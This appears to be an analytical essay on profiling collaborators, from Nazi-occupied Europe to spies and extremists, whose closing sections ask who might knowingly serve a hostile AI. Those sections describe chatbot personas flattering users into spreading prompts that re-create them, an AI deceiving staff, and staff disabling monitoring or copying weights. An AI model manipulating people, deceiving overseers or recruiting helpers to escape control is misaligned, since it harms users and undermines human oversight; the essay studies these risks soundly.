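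The best comparison group, people who faced the same choice, is also often missing. A Frenchman who joined the PPF to avoid forced labour should be compared with other men called up for it. A Soviet prisoner who became a camp guard should be compared with other prisoners, many of whom were starving too. Without such comparisons, a researcher can mistake the effects of hunger or conscription for traits that set collaborators apart.

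Finally, defendants shaped their stories to suit the court. In western Europe many pleaded poverty or pressure. Dean found that local policemen on trial in Belarus most often said they had been secretly passing information and weapons to the partisans. Few could support this as well as Evgenii Brazovskii, who had left a bomb in his police station when he deserted. Penter's *Local Collaborators on Trial* reports that a tribunal in Ukraine complained in 1950 that defendants were praising Soviet power, influencing witnesses and falsifying documents to get milder sentences. All these excuses played down any belief in the German cause.

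### Fifteen hundred German perpetrators

The sociologist Michael Mann's study of Germans involved in Nazi genocide is a good test of what samples that depend heavily on trials can show. Most of them served their own state, so they were not collaborators, but the evidence has the same problems. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?*, Mann examined the biographies of 1,581 presumed war criminals, 95 percent of them men, to see whether they were "real Nazis" or ordinary Germans.

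About a tenth of them belonged to groups that seemed relatively ordinary, namely the women, the Sudeten Germans from Czechoslovakia and the ethnic Germans recruited abroad after the German army arrived. Of the rest, about two-thirds were long-standing Nazis. Among the men whose prewar records Mann could find, a third had taken part in serious violence or stood out as fanatics.

The sample gives little support to the idea that the killers were social failures. It included many teachers, doctors, lawyers and policemen, and far fewer people from industry and agriculture, according to Times Higher Education's *Bitter ideology united killers* (2001). Ethnic Germans from territories Germany lost after the First World War were over-represented. Many had fled to Germany as political refugees and lived at first in camps where extremism flourished. Their uprooting fits one version of the marginality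 thesis, but Mann attributed their prominence to embittered nationalism.

There is little sign of mental disorder either. In *Nazis, II*, Mann (2012) writes that court psychologists assessed only a few defendants and usually found them sane. Most camp survivors remembered only a handful of guards as noticeably disturbed.

The main objection to the study is that Mann could count only people whom someone had already identified as war criminals. German authorities had investigated about 200,000 suspects by 2005 but charged fewer than 10 percent and convicted only half of those, according to an account of Lewy's book *Perpetrators* in the Jewish Independent. Omer Bartov, in *Guilt and Accountability in the Postwar Courtroom*, argues that West German courts trying low-level killers from two towns in Galicia sought to identify a type of perpetrator essentially different from other Germans. Courts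 that expect perpetrators to be fanatics may be quicker to convict defendants who seem fanatical.

Reserve Police Battalion 101, the subject of Browning's *Ordinary Men*, shows how strong selection effects can be. Mann found that 38 percent of its policemen were Nazi Party members, twice the rate among German men. Of the 13 convicted of war crimes, 10 were members, or 77 percent, which is about four times the rate among German men. Looking only at the convicted therefore doubles the overrepresentation of party members. A battalion of around 500 men implies that the courts convicted roughly 5 percent of the party members and 1 percent of the others.

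If long-standing Nazis were also about five times as likely as others to be recorded in the wider sample, they could make up two-thirds of that sample but only a little over a quarter of the population it came from. This illustrates how large the error could be, but it is not an estimate, because 13 men are too few and Mann's sample was not limited to people whom courts had convicted. The party members in the battalion may also have held higher ranks and committed worse crimes, in which case the courts had good reason to convict more of them.

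Other scholars describe the perpetrators differently. Claus-Christian Szejnmann, in *Perpetrators of the Holocaust*, reviews research that found committed ideologues among the organisers but mainly a cross-section of German and Austrian society among the shooters. He thinks the largest group probably became radical only after 1939, and he warns that biographical sources are often very limited, particularly for the lower classes. Daniel Goldhagen goes further in *A reply to my critics*, published by Library of Social Science, and calls the perpetrators a representative sample of adult Germans of their age. The matter is hard to settle because no comprehensive data set on Nazi perpetrators exists, as DW notes in an article on research that used such records for Argentina.

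Mann answers doubts about trial evidence by arguing that its bias can instead make killers look more ordinary than they were. Defendants said they had been frightened, disciplined or minor bureaucrats, and they denied holding Nazi beliefs. Anyone who trusted them would conclude that ordinary people had been trapped in a system without ideology. A party card from 1931 is better evidence than such a denial. This is a good reply to those who infer from testimony that the killers were ordinary, but it does not address selection, because it does not account for killers whom nobody identified.

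Mann also accepted that most of the perpetrators had not set out to kill on a large scale. He thought that experienced Nazis, who tended to rank higher, drew newer recruits into the killing. The shooters as a whole could therefore have been a broad cross-section of society, consistent with his findings, if his sample over-represents the experienced core. The sample is good evidence of who led the killing, but it can't reliably show what share of all the killers were Nazis beforehand.

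### Soviet Ukraine, where tribunals rarely acquitted

Soviet authorities arrested more than 320,000 citizens for collaboration between 1943 and 1953, including about 93,600 in Ukraine. Penter's study of the Ukrainian trials describes records made under far greater pressure than those in western Europe. Military tribunals heard the cases, mostly in secret, and defendants could not appeal. In 1946 only 18 of the tribunals' 134 leading and operational staff had a higher legal education. Interrogators sometimes beat confessions out of suspects.

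The tribunals acquitted only 2 or 3 percent of defendants, so officials did almost all the selecting earlier, when they decided whom to arrest. Neighbours' denunciations often started a case. The authorities interpreted treason so broadly that they tried women who had cooked and cleaned for SS units. One tribunal sentenced ten people who had worked in Germany to between seven and twenty years for making anti-Soviet speeches in Berlin and spreading rumours about good living conditions there. Yet most of the mining specialists in the Donbass coal region, including several who had held administrative posts under the Germans, kept their jobs because the state needed them. The files therefore probably underrepresent educated collaborators.

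The records also include people whose main offence was nationalism. In 1946, 61 percent of those convicted of treason in Ukraine came from the western regions, which had about a quarter of the population. That is 2.4 times their share of the population. Most of the western defendants had links to the Ukrainian nationalist underground, which was fighting Soviet rule.

Penter found that most defendants had no earlier conviction under Soviet rule. This is credible because the authorities wanted to present collaborators as people with anti-Soviet and criminal backgrounds, so they had no reason to hide convictions. But it is a weak test of whether people with convictions were over-represented, because most defendants could have had clean records even if convictions were much more common among them than in the general population.

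The defendants' motives seem to have been largely practical. Local policemen received the same food rations as German soldiers, some prisoners of war wanted to stay alive, and others hoped to avoid deportation to Germany. One man said his wife had made him join the police so they could live better. Antisemitism did not come up as a motive in any of the trials Penter studied, although she thinks it must have influenced some defendants. Soviet officials avoided the subject, and defendants had no reason to raise it.

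A few defendants do not look like outsiders. One man had trained at Trawniki, an SS camp in occupied Poland, and guarded death camps. He later fought in the Red Army, was wounded twice and won several medals. In 1949 a tribunal took his Red Army service into account and gave him a fairly mild sentence of 15 years. In other cases, coming from a poor peasant family could help, so defendants had reason to stress humble origins. A historian who relied on their speeches might overestimate how many were poor.

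### The records side by side

The table compares the main records. "Too marginal" means a record probably makes the people it is used to describe look more marginal than they were.

| Record | Coverage | Main result | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian treason statistics | 46,085 people punished, most of them NS members | Earlier convictions somewhat over-represented among men (ratio about 1.2 to 1.6) | Slightly too marginal, because many early leavers and profiteers are missing |
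| Danish party forms | 10 percent sample of DNSAP applications | Unremarkable class mix; higher-status people joined earlier | Small after 1933; many founders missing |
| Danish convictions | 5,152 men sampled | Earlier convictions over-represented (ratio about 2.7), above all among non-Nazis | Too marginal for party members |
| Dutch personal files | 45 NSB members in Amsterdam | Many kept friends and relatives outside the party | Unclear; small sample from one city |
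| Belgian trial files | 326 Flemish collaborators | Mostly young and lower class; 40 percent had only ideological motives | Too marginal on class, because few business leaders stood trial |
| French police and court files | Local studies, mainly Marseille | Rooted party members before the war, more drifters later, criminals in the German police's service | Unclear, because counts are scarce |
| Danish military judgments | 700 men in German service | 19 percent had earlier convictions (ratio about 2.6) | Too marginal for Waffen-SS men, because the sample has too many from other forces |
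| Waffen-SS officer biographies | 100 Swiss, Swedish and Danish officers | Educated and well integrated | Far too successful to represent ordinary volunteers |
| German perpetrator biographies | 1,581 people | Mostly long-standing Nazis; many professionals | Probably too many leaders and committed Nazis |
| Soviet Ukrainian trials | Over 600 records, mostly of policemen | Most had no earlier conviction; practical motives common | Too few educated collaborators; political beliefs hidden |

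Nothing in these records suggests that most collaborators were criminals. But the records measure different things, so ratios from different countries are not directly comparable.

### Four patterns

Comparisons within a single record are more reliable. If a court is twice as likely to convict poor collaborators as rich ones in both 1941 and 1944, the poor are overrepresented in its files for both years, but a rise in their share between those years is probably real. Such comparisons can test four patterns even where the overall level of marginality is uncertain.

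Leaders generally had higher status than followers, and the early backers of the NSB, the VNV and NS were often people of high social standing. Szejnmann describes the leaders of the Reich Security Head Office, which organised much of the genocide, as men from the middle and upper levels of German society. This contradicts Arendt's picture of the leaders as failures, at least on class. However, leaders of most parties have more education and money than their members, so we cannot tell whether the gap was unusual without figures for rival parties. High status also does not rule out a broken career or mental illness.

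The difference between early and late recruits is better documented. Among the non-Nazi Danes in German service, later recruits were worse off than earlier ones. The same was true in the Marseille PPF, though the evidence there is weaker. Dean, writing about Poland, offers a reason that may apply more widely. At the start, many people expected the Germans to stay and adapted to them, but by the end it was foolish to keep collaborating unless one was already implicated in Nazi crimes.

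Late recruits seem to have been more marginal mainly where the cause was unpopular or losing, as we would expect from Christiansen's idea of group resistance. The NSB's cautious latecomers and the broadening of the German Nazi Party show that joining late was not always a sign of marginality. In Germany, late recruits were joining a party in power and had little to fear from their neighbours.

Armed auxiliaries were often more marginal than party members, but probably not because they carried weapons. The Norwegians punished for "active" treason, the late non-Nazi recruits in Denmark and the criminals in the service of the German police in France all fit the pattern. The Waffen-SS fits it less well because it tried to keep convicted men out, and so do the Ukrainian policemen, most of whom had no earlier conviction. Who joined seems to have depended more on pay, protection from the police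 and entry rules.

Research on the motives of local killers also shows that many of them need not have been misfits. Szejnmann cites Michael MacQueen, who divided Lithuanian perpetrators into six types: people who wanted revenge on the Soviets, careerists, former Soviet helpers trying to prove their new loyalty, the greedy, antisemites, and people who were recruited by chance. Dean's list for police volunteers in Belarus and Ukraine was almost the same, but added sadists and people who wanted power. He thought ambitious, self-made careerists were especially important in the active core. Such men may have been dissatisfied with their position, but they could take advantage of an opportunity.

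The evidence that strong local roots brought in more ordinary people is promising but mixed. Among the convicted Danes, signs of disadvantage were rarest in the German minority, more common among the Danish Nazis and most common among men from neither group. Differences between town and country could explain the gap in convictions between the first two groups, but the third group would probably still stand out.

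The test is weaker elsewhere. The Norwegian county figures do not show what kind of people joined, and armed collaborators in Flanders and Wallonia came from similar classes. Western Ukraine had a strong nationalist movement and many convictions, but the Soviet tribunals were also trying to destroy that movement, and Penter does not give separate figures for the western defendants' backgrounds.

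## Why a social profile picks out few future collaborators

Historians who study known collaborators can work out what share of them had a criminal record. An official in 1939 who wanted to identify future collaborators would instead have needed to know what share of people with a criminal record would collaborate. That share can be tiny even if people with a record are heavily over-represented among collaborators, because most people never collaborate.

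### From the group to the individual

Roughly 60,000 people were members of NS at some point during the occupation, and Statistisk Sentralbyrå's rates imply that Norway had about 2.5 million people over 15. The base rate, meaning the share of that population who were ever members during the occupation, was therefore about 2.4 percent.

Suppose that 10 percent of these people, or 250,000, had a trait that doubled the chance of joining. If x is the chance for someone without the trait, the average chance of 2.4 percent equals 0.9x + 0.1 × 2x, or 1.1x. So x is about 2.2 percent, and the chance for someone with the trait is about 4.4 percent. About 10,900 of the 250,000 people with the trait would join and 239,100 would not. The party's other 49,100 members, 82 percent of the total, would lack the trait.

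The table repeats the calculation for a trait that makes joining five times as likely, and for a much rarer act. Espionage is one such act, and knowingly serving a hostile AI might be another.

| Base rate | Effect of the trait | People with the trait who do it | Share of those who do it who lack the trait |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2.4% | Doubles the chance | 4.4% | 82% |
| 2.4% | Five times the chance | 8.6% | 64% |
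| 1 in 10,000 | Doubles the chance | 1 in 5,500 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Five times the chance | 1 in 2,800 | 64% |

In the last row, 250 Norwegians would commit the act. Officials who watched all 250,000 people with the trait would find 89 of the 250 and miss the other 161.

In real records, the chance that someone with a trait will collaborate is the over-representation ratio multiplied by the base rate. Norway had an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 men with an earlier conviction, and only 2,356 of them, or 3 to 4 percent, were punished as collaborators. Among Danish men who were neither Nazis nor members of the German minority, the ratio was as high as 4.4 but the base rate was only 0.4 percent, so fewer than 2 percent of those with a criminal record were convicted of collaboration. Even if the Verdun study's 7 percent difference between towns is real, an official could learn almost nothing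 from it about any one resident.

Combining traits makes a profile more accurate but also makes it fit fewer people. Suppose that three unrelated traits each double the chance of joining NS and that each occurs in 10 percent of the population. Someone with all three has a 14 percent chance of joining. But only 2,500 Norwegians would have all three, and they would account for only about 360 of the party's 60,000 members. Real traits also tend to overlap. If many people with convictions are also unemployed, learning that a convicted man has no job less than doubles his estimated chance of joining.

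### Looking for spies

Espionage by insiders resembles collaboration in that people knowingly help a foreign power against their own country. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. The data come from open sources and include no comparison group, so they can show what known spies were like but not who is likely to become one.

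The typical spy also changed. Of those who began in the 1980s, 55 percent were under 30, and many were enlisted servicemen hoping to make money. Of those who began in 1990 or later, only 16 percent were under 30 and half were at least 40. A security officer who relied on the 1980s profile would have looked for the wrong people in later decades.

One trait seems to have lasted, since 91 percent of the 209 were men. But Herbig notes that four times as many men as women held government and military jobs with access to secrets. If men made up 80 percent of the people with access, their share of the spies was only about 1.1 times as high. The sample also leaves out uncaught spies. The FBI watches the entrances of embassies that might buy secrets, so people who walk in to offer their services are probably easier to catch than those who make contact more discreetly.

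Researchers have studied the polygraph, or lie detector, more closely as a screening method. It measures physical responses during questioning, so it isn't a social profile, but the same arithmetic applies. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002), the report of a US National Academies committee chaired by Fienberg, gives a hypothetical example of an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If the agency makes the test sensitive enough to catch eight spies, about 1,600 people fail, of whom only one in 200 is a spy. If it sets the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches two spies and misses eight.

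In the first version of the example, 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of all employees fail the test, a ratio of 5. No ratio for criminal records in the Norwegian or Danish files is that high. Real screening could be worse than the example, which assumes that no spy tries to beat the test. The committee found almost no evidence on the test's accuracy in realistic security screening, and no studies of its use on alleged spies or terrorists.

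Screening applicants is even harder, according to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the committee's full report. An investigator might discover something a serving spy has done, but a future spy may not yet have thought of spying. Anyone trying to identify collaborators before an invasion would have had the same difficulty.

### Looking for violent extremists

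The evidence on violent extremism is larger and includes comparison groups. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combined 127 studies from 20 democratic countries. The table gives some of its average correlations between various factors and radical behaviour (terrorism and lesser political violence). A correlation of 0 means no link, 1 means a perfect link, and a negative figure means the factor goes with less violence.

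| Factor | Correlation |
|---|---:|
| More education | −0.04 |
| Receiving welfare | 0.06 |
| Poor integration into society | 0.11 |
| Radical relatives | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.19 |
| Deviant or radical friends | 0.30 |
| Criminal history | 0.35 |
| Recent job loss | 0.37 |
| Earlier imprisonment | 0.63 |

These results give the marginality thesis mixed support. Crime and job loss are fairly strongly linked to extremist violence, but poor integration, the factor Sartre and Arendt emphasized most, is only weakly linked to it. The figures are uncertain because most rest on only two to seven samples, and results for the same factor often differed greatly between samples.

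Even the stronger correlations barely help with prediction. Suppose researchers compare 100 violent extremists with 100 other people and find that 50 of the extremists and 17 of the others have a criminal record. The correlation is 0.35, the same as in the table. In a country where one person in 10,000 becomes a violent extremist, about 3 in 10,000 people with a record will become one. A correlation of 0.63 could raise this to about 6 in 10,000. Radical beliefs narrow the search, but Wolfowicz and colleagues note that fewer than 1 percent of people who hold them ever act on them violently.

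Professionals who assess possible extremists often use checklists. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six of these tools, with 1,106 participants. None of the studies assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. For the most studied tool, the TRAP-18, the average correlation with violence was 0.62, but the outcome was already known when the raters scored each person. Someone who knows that a man carried out an attack may find warning signs in his biography that would have seemed trivial beforehand. Most of the studies also relied on public sources such as news reports, which probably describe attackers' pasts in more detail than other people's.

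Different assessors can also get different results from the same tool. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement between two experienced researchers using the ERG22+ was 0.93. Among 33 trained practitioners who used it on two cases, agreement was only 0.47 and 0.59. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues consider the tools useful as checklists but advise against basing important security decisions on them alone. In another review, Clesle (2024) also found that data on predictive accuracy were rarely available.

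Attitudes might identify future collaborators better than social background does. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries and compared 12 factors that earlier research had linked to a willingness to use violence for a cause. The three with the most consistent links were moral justification of violence, an obsessive passion for the cause and a feeling that one's group suffers discrimination. The link with moral justification is hardly surprising, since believing violence is justified is so close to being willing to use it. Most of the people surveyed were ordinary supporters of a governing party or a religion, and the study did not track what they went on to do. Such attitudes also rarely appear in official records, and people who plan to act on them have good reason to lie.

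### Friends, recruiters, positions and the expected winner

A profile of fixed traits leaves out circumstances that could affect whether a person collaborates, such as having relatives or friends who already collaborate, being approached by a recruiter, holding a useful position, or believing that the occupier will win.

The evidence is strongest for relatives and friends. In addition to the correlations in the table, a 2022 review, *Is radicalization a family issue?*, found that people with extremist relatives were more likely to be radical, but found no evidence of a link with family violence. Friends or relatives recruited 11 of the 66 Americans who began spying in 1990 or later and whose route into espionage is known. But most of this research is retrospective, and people also choose friends who already share their views.

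Norway is a rare case with data from before the occupation. In the 1933 election, seven years before the invasion, NS won almost three-quarters of its rural votes in Akershus, Hedmark, Oppland and Telemark. After the war, Statistisk Sentralbyrå found that these four counties had the highest rates outside Oslo of men held liable for treason. Prewar support therefore predicted well where collaborators would be common, as one would expect if members recruited people around them. But it did little to identify individual collaborators, since even in Oppland about 96 percent of men were never held liable.

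Knowing that a recruiter approached someone mostly helps explain a betrayal after it has happened. Of the same 66 American spies, 59 percent had volunteered. The rest had been recruited, but nobody knows how many other people turned a recruiter down, so the chance that someone who is approached will agree could be 5 percent or 50 percent. Recruiters also pick people who seem likely to accept, so part of the apparent effect of an approach may come from the recruiter's judgement of character.

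A useful position is better evidence that someone could collaborate than that they will. Herbig lists opportunity among the necessary elements of espionage, but nearly everyone with access to secrets keeps them. Current access is not essential either. Of the Americans who began spying in 1990 or later, 44 percent held no current security clearance, and some used accomplices, theft or papers they had kept from an old job. One engineer, unhappy with the terms of his early retirement from Lockheed, took classified documents about naval programmes with him and later tried to sell them for $100,000.

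The evidence is weakest for belief in the likely winner. NS grew fastest in late 1940, when Germany dominated Europe. It gained only about 2,100 members in 1943 and shrank slightly in the first nine months of 1944. This fits the idea that people join the side they expect to win. But growth had already slowed sharply in 1941, well before Germany was clearly losing, perhaps because the most willing had already joined. In Christiansen's Danish sample, more non-Nazis entered German service in 1944–45 than in the four years before, though the pay may have mattered more to them than who would win. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to know what individuals expected before they chose a side.

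### When a profile might still help

Profiling works best when a trait is rare and strongly linked to the act. Belonging to Denmark's German minority came close to being such a trait. The minority's men were less than 1 percent of Danish men but almost a quarter of those convicted of non-economic collaboration, and one in four men in the minority was convicted of it. A Danish government preparing for an invasion in 1939 would have had some reason to pay attention to the minority's Nazi organisations. But if it had locked up every man in the minority, it would have held about 8,000 who were never convicted of such collaboration, and still missed three-quarters of those who were.

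A weak profile can also be useful if a second check requires few resources and harms no one. In the polygraph example, 1,600 employees failed the sensitive test, eight of them spies. If a discreet review of records identifies 80 percent of those spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent employees, about 86 people are left to investigate, six of them spies. The second check has to use different information, because one that is also affected by nervousness will flag many of the same innocent people again.

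Wrongly flagging people does harm when a flag has serious consequences. The National Research Council warned that agencies might have to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, and lose their contribution to national security, to improve the chance of catching one threat. Fienberg added that too much faith in screening can lead agencies to neglect other precautions, such as regular security reviews. In work on extremism, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues list needless surveillance, stigma and longer sentences among the harms of overestimating risk.

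Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that badly chosen risk factors can stigmatise whole communities and so increase the risk of radicalisation. Some Danish and Dutch Nazis withdrew into their own circle when others shunned them. Unlike these party members, someone wrongly flagged because of a criminal record or a relative's politics would face suspicion without having chosen a side.

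## Who might knowingly serve a hostile AI

A person knowingly serves a hostile AI if they understand that it is acting against human interests and help it anyway. Nobody has identified a group that has done this, so there are no members or files to study. The nearest evidence, mostly from 2025 and 2026, is about people who want AI to replace humanity, people devoted to a chatbot, people who would accept AI rule, and staff with access that a hostile AI would need.

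The definition leaves out many people who could be useful to a hostile AI. A technician who copies a file for an AI posing as the head of security has been deceived. A courier hired by a shell company doesn't know who the client is. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot, or expects AI to do more good than harm, hasn't sided with an AI against anyone.

A person who starts helping a hostile AI in good faith becomes a knowing helper only if they continue after learning that it is hostile. In postwar Norway, party membership was enough for a conviction, but people use AI legally every day, so investigators would have to establish what each suspect knew and when.

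### People who want AI to replace humanity

AI successionists believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that people should hand the world over to it, even if humans then die out. They come closest to the definition because some of them would openly accept that harm.

*The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the event, which was about the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. When former congressman Brad Carson said AI should be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

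*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took this to mean that AI should replace our species, though Musk did not say whether humans would survive.

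The successionists who get quoted are hardly failures or outcasts. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* (Landymore) reports on a Wall Street Journal essay that found successionist views among prominent figures in the technology industry. But a believer needs money, connections or a readership to be invited to a symposium or quoted in a newspaper, and there may be many unemployed successionists whom no one has interviewed. Gutmann's sample of high-ranking SS officers gave a similarly flattering picture of the volunteers.

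The label also covers people who disagree with one another. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) recounts that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes and explained that he wanted technology to transform people radically. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still want transformed versions of themselves to supersede the human species. Such people would have good reason to resist an AI that left them out.

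Even a committed successionist might not help a hostile AI. Faggella's successor has to be worthy, and an AI that lied to its makers and killed people for some trivial purpose might not qualify. The writer David Shapiro, a former successionist, sets out the case for successionism in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). One of the arguments is that nothing about humans physically guarantees that they will always be superior to machines. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that anyone should help the machines win. The danger is that an AI could persuade a believer that it was the worthy successor, and the believer would then help it, knowing what it meant to do to everyone else.

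### Users devoted to a chatbot

Reports about people strongly attached to chatbots suggest a much more troubled kind of helper. In 2025 Adele Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes users who believed they had awakened a conscious character, or persona, in their chatbot and began to act on its behalf. They posted manifestos the chatbot had written and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some saved instructions for re-creating their persona on another company's model, and others campaigned for AI rights.

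Lopez thought the strongest predictors were psychedelic or heavy cannabis use, an interest in mysticism, and mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury. This resembles the old picture of collaborators as disturbed people. But Lopez also found people "from all walks of life", including grandmothers, teenage boys and successful software developers, and most users had not seemed like people who would start such a project.

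The predictors are impressions, because Lopez had no comparison group of other Reddit users. The search also missed everyone who kept the relationship private, and it could detect an illness or drug habit only if the user had written about it. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes the same search, so it adds no independent evidence.

Many Reddit accounts contain dated posts from before the user encountered the persona. A researcher who drew a random sample of these users could check whether they were already isolated or ill, which the Dutch and Danish postwar trial records rarely allow.

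The timing suggests that circumstances mattered as well as personality. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, shortly after OpenAI updated ChatGPT 4o, the model involved in most of them. The phenomenon declined in August, when OpenAI retired 4o. The number of vulnerable people can hardly have changed that much in a few months.

Few of these users fit the definition of knowing service, because most thought they were helping a friend. One commenter on Lopez's article suggested that they saw themselves as giving humanitarian aid to sentient beings in trouble. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought that many also acted from an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. The personas often called their users "Flamebearer", a title that could give them the sense of belonging that Sartre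 thought collaborators sought.

Lopez reports that users most often recovered from these relationships when the chatbot told too blatant a lie. If so, many people who help an AI out of affection would stop once they understood what it was doing, though others might not. When OpenAI retired 4o, users grieved as if they had lost a friend or lover, and their campaign brought the model back within days.

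### Troubled users and the cases people notice

Most people who are attached to a chatbot never appear in a Reddit search or a newspaper. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. Among a billion users, 0.15 percent would be 1.5 million people.

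The two figures suggest that more than half of the emotionally attached users showed no signs of psychosis or mania. Even if everyone with such signs was also attached, they would make up only 47 percent of the attached group (0.07 / 0.15).

This result depends on what OpenAI could detect, and the company cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to measure. In later work on recognising danger in conversations, it noted that the signals can be subtle, spread across many messages or hidden in ordinary talk. A person who calmly agrees with an AI's aims might show no signs of distress.

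Researchers at OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use it daily for a month. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more. Either way, recruiting people in advance is a better method than waiting until a crisis brings them to notice.

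Early writers on collaboration mistakenly generalized from conspicuous people, such as expelled politicians and gangsters. We could make the same mistake with public cases of troubled chatbot users. If journalists are much more likely to hear about an AI's mentally ill helpers than about its other helpers, most known cases could involve mental illness even if most helpers were mentally healthy. Troubled people could still be over-represented among all the helpers, just as people with criminal records were among the Danes convicted of collaboration.

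### What surveys ask about AI rule

In the autumn of 2025 Rasmussen Reports, an American polling company, asked 1,496 likely voters under 40 whether they would take power away from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI authority over most public policy. Forty-one percent said they would, and 35 percent said they would let an AI control the world's largest militaries (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2025).

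The wording encouraged these answers. The policy question began with the statement that many Americans were unhappy with their government, and asked people to assume that AI continued to improve. In the military question, the AI's purpose was to reduce deaths from war. Both questions described a helpful AI, so a yes showed trust or frustration rather than a wish to see humans harmed.

The survey can test whether marginal people are more willing to accept AI rule. The table uses data from Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) and combines strong and moderate support for AI control of policy. The ratio is each group's support divided by the whole sample's 41 percent.

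| Group | People surveyed | Support | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income under $30,000 | 312 | 41% | 1.0 |
| Income of $200,000 or more | 65 | 45% | 1.1 |
| Married | 439 | 43% | 1.0 |
| Not dating or in a relationship | 441 | 34% | 0.8 |
| Living alone | 378 | 43% | 1.0 |
| Religion very important | 473 | 54% | 1.3 |
| Religion not at all important | 321 | 22% | 0.5 |
| Did not finish high school | 86 | 70% | 1.7 |
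| College degree | 442 | 34% | 0.8 |

Poor and single people were no more supportive of AI rule than others, and religious people were much more supportive than those for whom religion did not matter. Only the education results fit the marginality thesis, and the figure for people who had not finished high school could be off by about ten percentage points. In The Washington Times (2025), Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market group involved in the poll, attributed the overall result to young voters' belief that the system was failing them. But support did not fall as income rose, which counts against economic failure as the main reason.

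Other questions produce very different results. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about several hopeful visions of a future with AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). People under 30 were more worried about AI than people over 60. Yet about half of those under 30 in the Rasmussen survey supported AI control of policy, which suggests that many people's views on the subject are not firm.

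None of these polls asked whether people would help an AI that was harming humans. Even a direct question would reveal little. If one person in 100,000 were willing, a poll of 2,000 people would have a 2 percent chance of including one. Nearly all the positive answers would be jokes, mistakes or protests, and anyone who was willing would have reason to deny it.

### Staff with privileged access

An engineer who could switch off a hostile AI's monitoring or copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could be more useful to it than thousands of devoted users. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the guest argues that few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may affect all of civilisation.

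The public knows about those beliefs mainly from remarks and estimates. Many of the remarks concern "handover", the idea that humanity should survive but entrust its future to an AI. Teslo spoke to someone building AI at a large company who thought permanent AI rule was not the best outcome but saw no other option "once we achieve superintelligence, which we cannot stop at this point". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, and a larger share inside the companies. Teslo is a single observer who had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks.

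Company leaders deny that handover is their aim. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November 2026, though Williams was not convinced. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan for a world with superintelligent AI.

Supporters of handover want a benevolent ruler, so their support does not mean they would be willing to serve a hostile AI. If they handed power to an AI that had fooled them, they would be victims of deception. The sense that nothing can stop AI matters more here. Someone who already believed that AI would take control whatever anyone did might see little point in resisting a system they discovered was hostile. Many people in the occupied countries likewise adapted to the Germans because they expected the occupation to last.

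Social distance from the public could also matter. Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, told an interviewer that people should be angry at AI developers because nearly everyone would lose their jobs, but added, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." If Christiansen was right about group resistance, public disapproval may have little effect on staff whose friends and colleagues all work in AI. Most of those colleagues would presumably still be horrified by anyone who helped a hostile system.

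### How far an AI resembles an occupier

The Germans could offer recruits status, money, a cause and a place on the winning side, and an AI could offer some version of each. Lopez's users received titles and a mission. An AI that could earn or steal money could pay its helpers. Successionism or AI rights could provide the cause. As for the winning side, the person Teslo spoke to already thought superintelligence was unstoppable.

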